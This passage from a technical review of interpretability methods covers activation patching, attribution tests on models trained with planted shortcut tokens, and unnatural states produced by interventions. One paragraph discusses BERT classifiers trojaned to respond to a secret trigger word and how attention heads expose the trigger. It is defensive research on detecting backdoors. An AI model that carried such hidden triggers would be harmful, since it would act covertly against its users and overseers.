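Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of producing the altered run: adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, and swapping those words for similar ones. When GPT-2 XL completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as swaps did. In another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads, and noise made one helpful head look harmful. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't otherwise occur, and they recommend swaps, the method Amirzadeh and colleagues used.

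What a patch tests also depends on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting altered vectors into a normal run tests whether the model needs the original ones, while putting original vectors into an altered run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, as in the retention test on media-bias classifiers. Value patching is the first kind of test. If a biography has six cues, BERT may not need any one of them, although each could settle the pronoun alone. A low score for a later cue therefore doesn't show that BERT is unable to use it.

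Both papers prefer differences between scores to probabilities. Suppose "his" leads "her" by 6 points before the softmax. If only these two words compete, "his" has a probability of 0.998. A patch that removes 3 points lowers the probability to 0.953, and removing another 3 lowers it to 0.5. Measured by probability, the second change looks ten times as large as the first.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

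In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created known causes by changing what a model learns. They added new tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to the vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and made them determine the label. In the simplest version, the label depends on one token. In a second, that token affects the label only if another special token is present. In a third, both tokens appear and the label depends on their order. The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger.

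They then checked that the models used the shortcut. On test texts that contained one, BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time. A good explanation should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method put at the top for BERT (in first place for the single token, in the first two places otherwise):

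| Method | Sentences: single token | Sentences: in context | Sentences: order | Full reviews: single token | Full reviews: in context | Full reviews: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
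| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

(The sentences and full texts are film reviews. The [MASK] baseline results use scores before the final sigmoid and 1,000 steps.)

Gradient times input, which Ding and Koehn used for their main results, did badly on BERT, though on an LSTM it found the single token every time. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why gradient length works on BERT, but not why gradient times input fails.

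A possible reason is that BERT normalises each token's summed embedding before the first layer, so making the vector longer or shorter has almost no effect. Gradient times input measures the effect of that change, so its score should be close to zero for every token if one takes the gradient at the summed embedding. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline shrinks the embeddings in the same way, which would explain why its results are identical. Anyone applying Ding and Koehn's methods to BERT should check where in the model they take the gradient.

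Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested those of a recurrent classifier in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles could predict the label, so the classifier must have relied on them to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. As in other recurrent classifiers, the recurrent layers may have passed information about the articles to other positions before the attention layer.

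For BERT, some evidence comes from classifiers that researchers trained to respond to a secret trigger word. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) looked for heads in which most tokens attend most strongly to the trigger, and found them in 90 of 95 such classifiers and in none of 94 ordinary ones. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) describes attention moving to the trigger from meaningful words and from [SEP]. Attention can therefore reveal a planted cause, but recognising these heads requires knowing the trigger, and averaging over all 144 heads could hide them.

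A planted token is also easier to find than most natural causes because it is rare and determines the answer on its own. A method that ranked words by rarity would get a perfect score. A method that finds one shortcut may still miss another. On full film reviews, gradient times input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 with the single token to 0.35 when the token determined the answer only together with another token. *GECOBench* (2024) is less artificial because it uses ordinary words. Each of its sentences has male, female and non-binary versions that differ only in gendered words, so those words are the known cause.

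### Unusual internal states

An edited vector can be as far from what a model normally processes as a text full of blanks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural vectors all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found similar departures from natural vectors with three common kinds of intervention on real networks.

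An altered vector that differs from natural ones is harmless if the difference has no effect on the rest of the network. But the difference can also activate a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, and this pathway may produce the answer the researcher expected. The intervention would then seem to confirm a false explanation. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk with an extra training loss that keeps altered vectors closer to natural ones, which they present as a first step.

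Hao and Linzen's strongest edit is open to this objection. With $\alpha=5$, a coordinate $\lambda_j$ becomes $-4\lambda_j$, which is four times as large and opposite in sign. The milder mirror-image edit showed the same pattern and is better evidence. Value patching uses vectors that the model produced, but it combines a woman's name with a text that is otherwise about a man. Madsen and colleagues raise a similar objection to the attention weights that Jain and Wallace set by hand.

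### When the other tests disagree

Ding and Koehn found gradient times input more plausible than gradient length for SmoothGrad on their Transformer, but on masked models gradient length did better in the translation and masking tests. Gradient length also did better on BERT in tests with planted shortcuts, which is a good reason to prefer it for finding which words matter. But the single-token shortcut has no attractor, so it can't show whether a method gets the direction of a word's effect right. A fairer test for agreement would plant two competing tokens and a rule for which one determines the label.

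Patching could settle disagreements between methods about single sentences. Suppose one method ranks "likes" first in "The author that likes the teachers [MASK] happy", and another ranks "author" first. A plausibility test that credits only the subject scores the second method higher. Hiding either word may barely change the prediction, because the other still marks the singular, and both methods may give consistent rankings when the nouns change. The tester can take value vectors from "The authors that like the teachers [MASK] happy", insert them into the original sentence one word at a time, and measure the change in $S_{\text{is}}-S_{\text{are}}$. If the patch for "author" has by far the larger effect, the second ranking is better.

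If neither patch has much effect, the tester can reverse the process and put the singular vectors into the plural sentence. If either vector alone then restores "is", both words should count as cues, and it was a mistake to count only one in the plausibility test. The result is most reliable in an early layer, where the patched vector contains the least information from neighbouring words. It is also safer to keep only sentences where patches in several layers identify the same word.

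Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before using it to explain the model of interest, by training models that must use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. For attention in BERT, the tester could also use this trial to settle which heads to use and how to combine them before looking at any agreement sentence.
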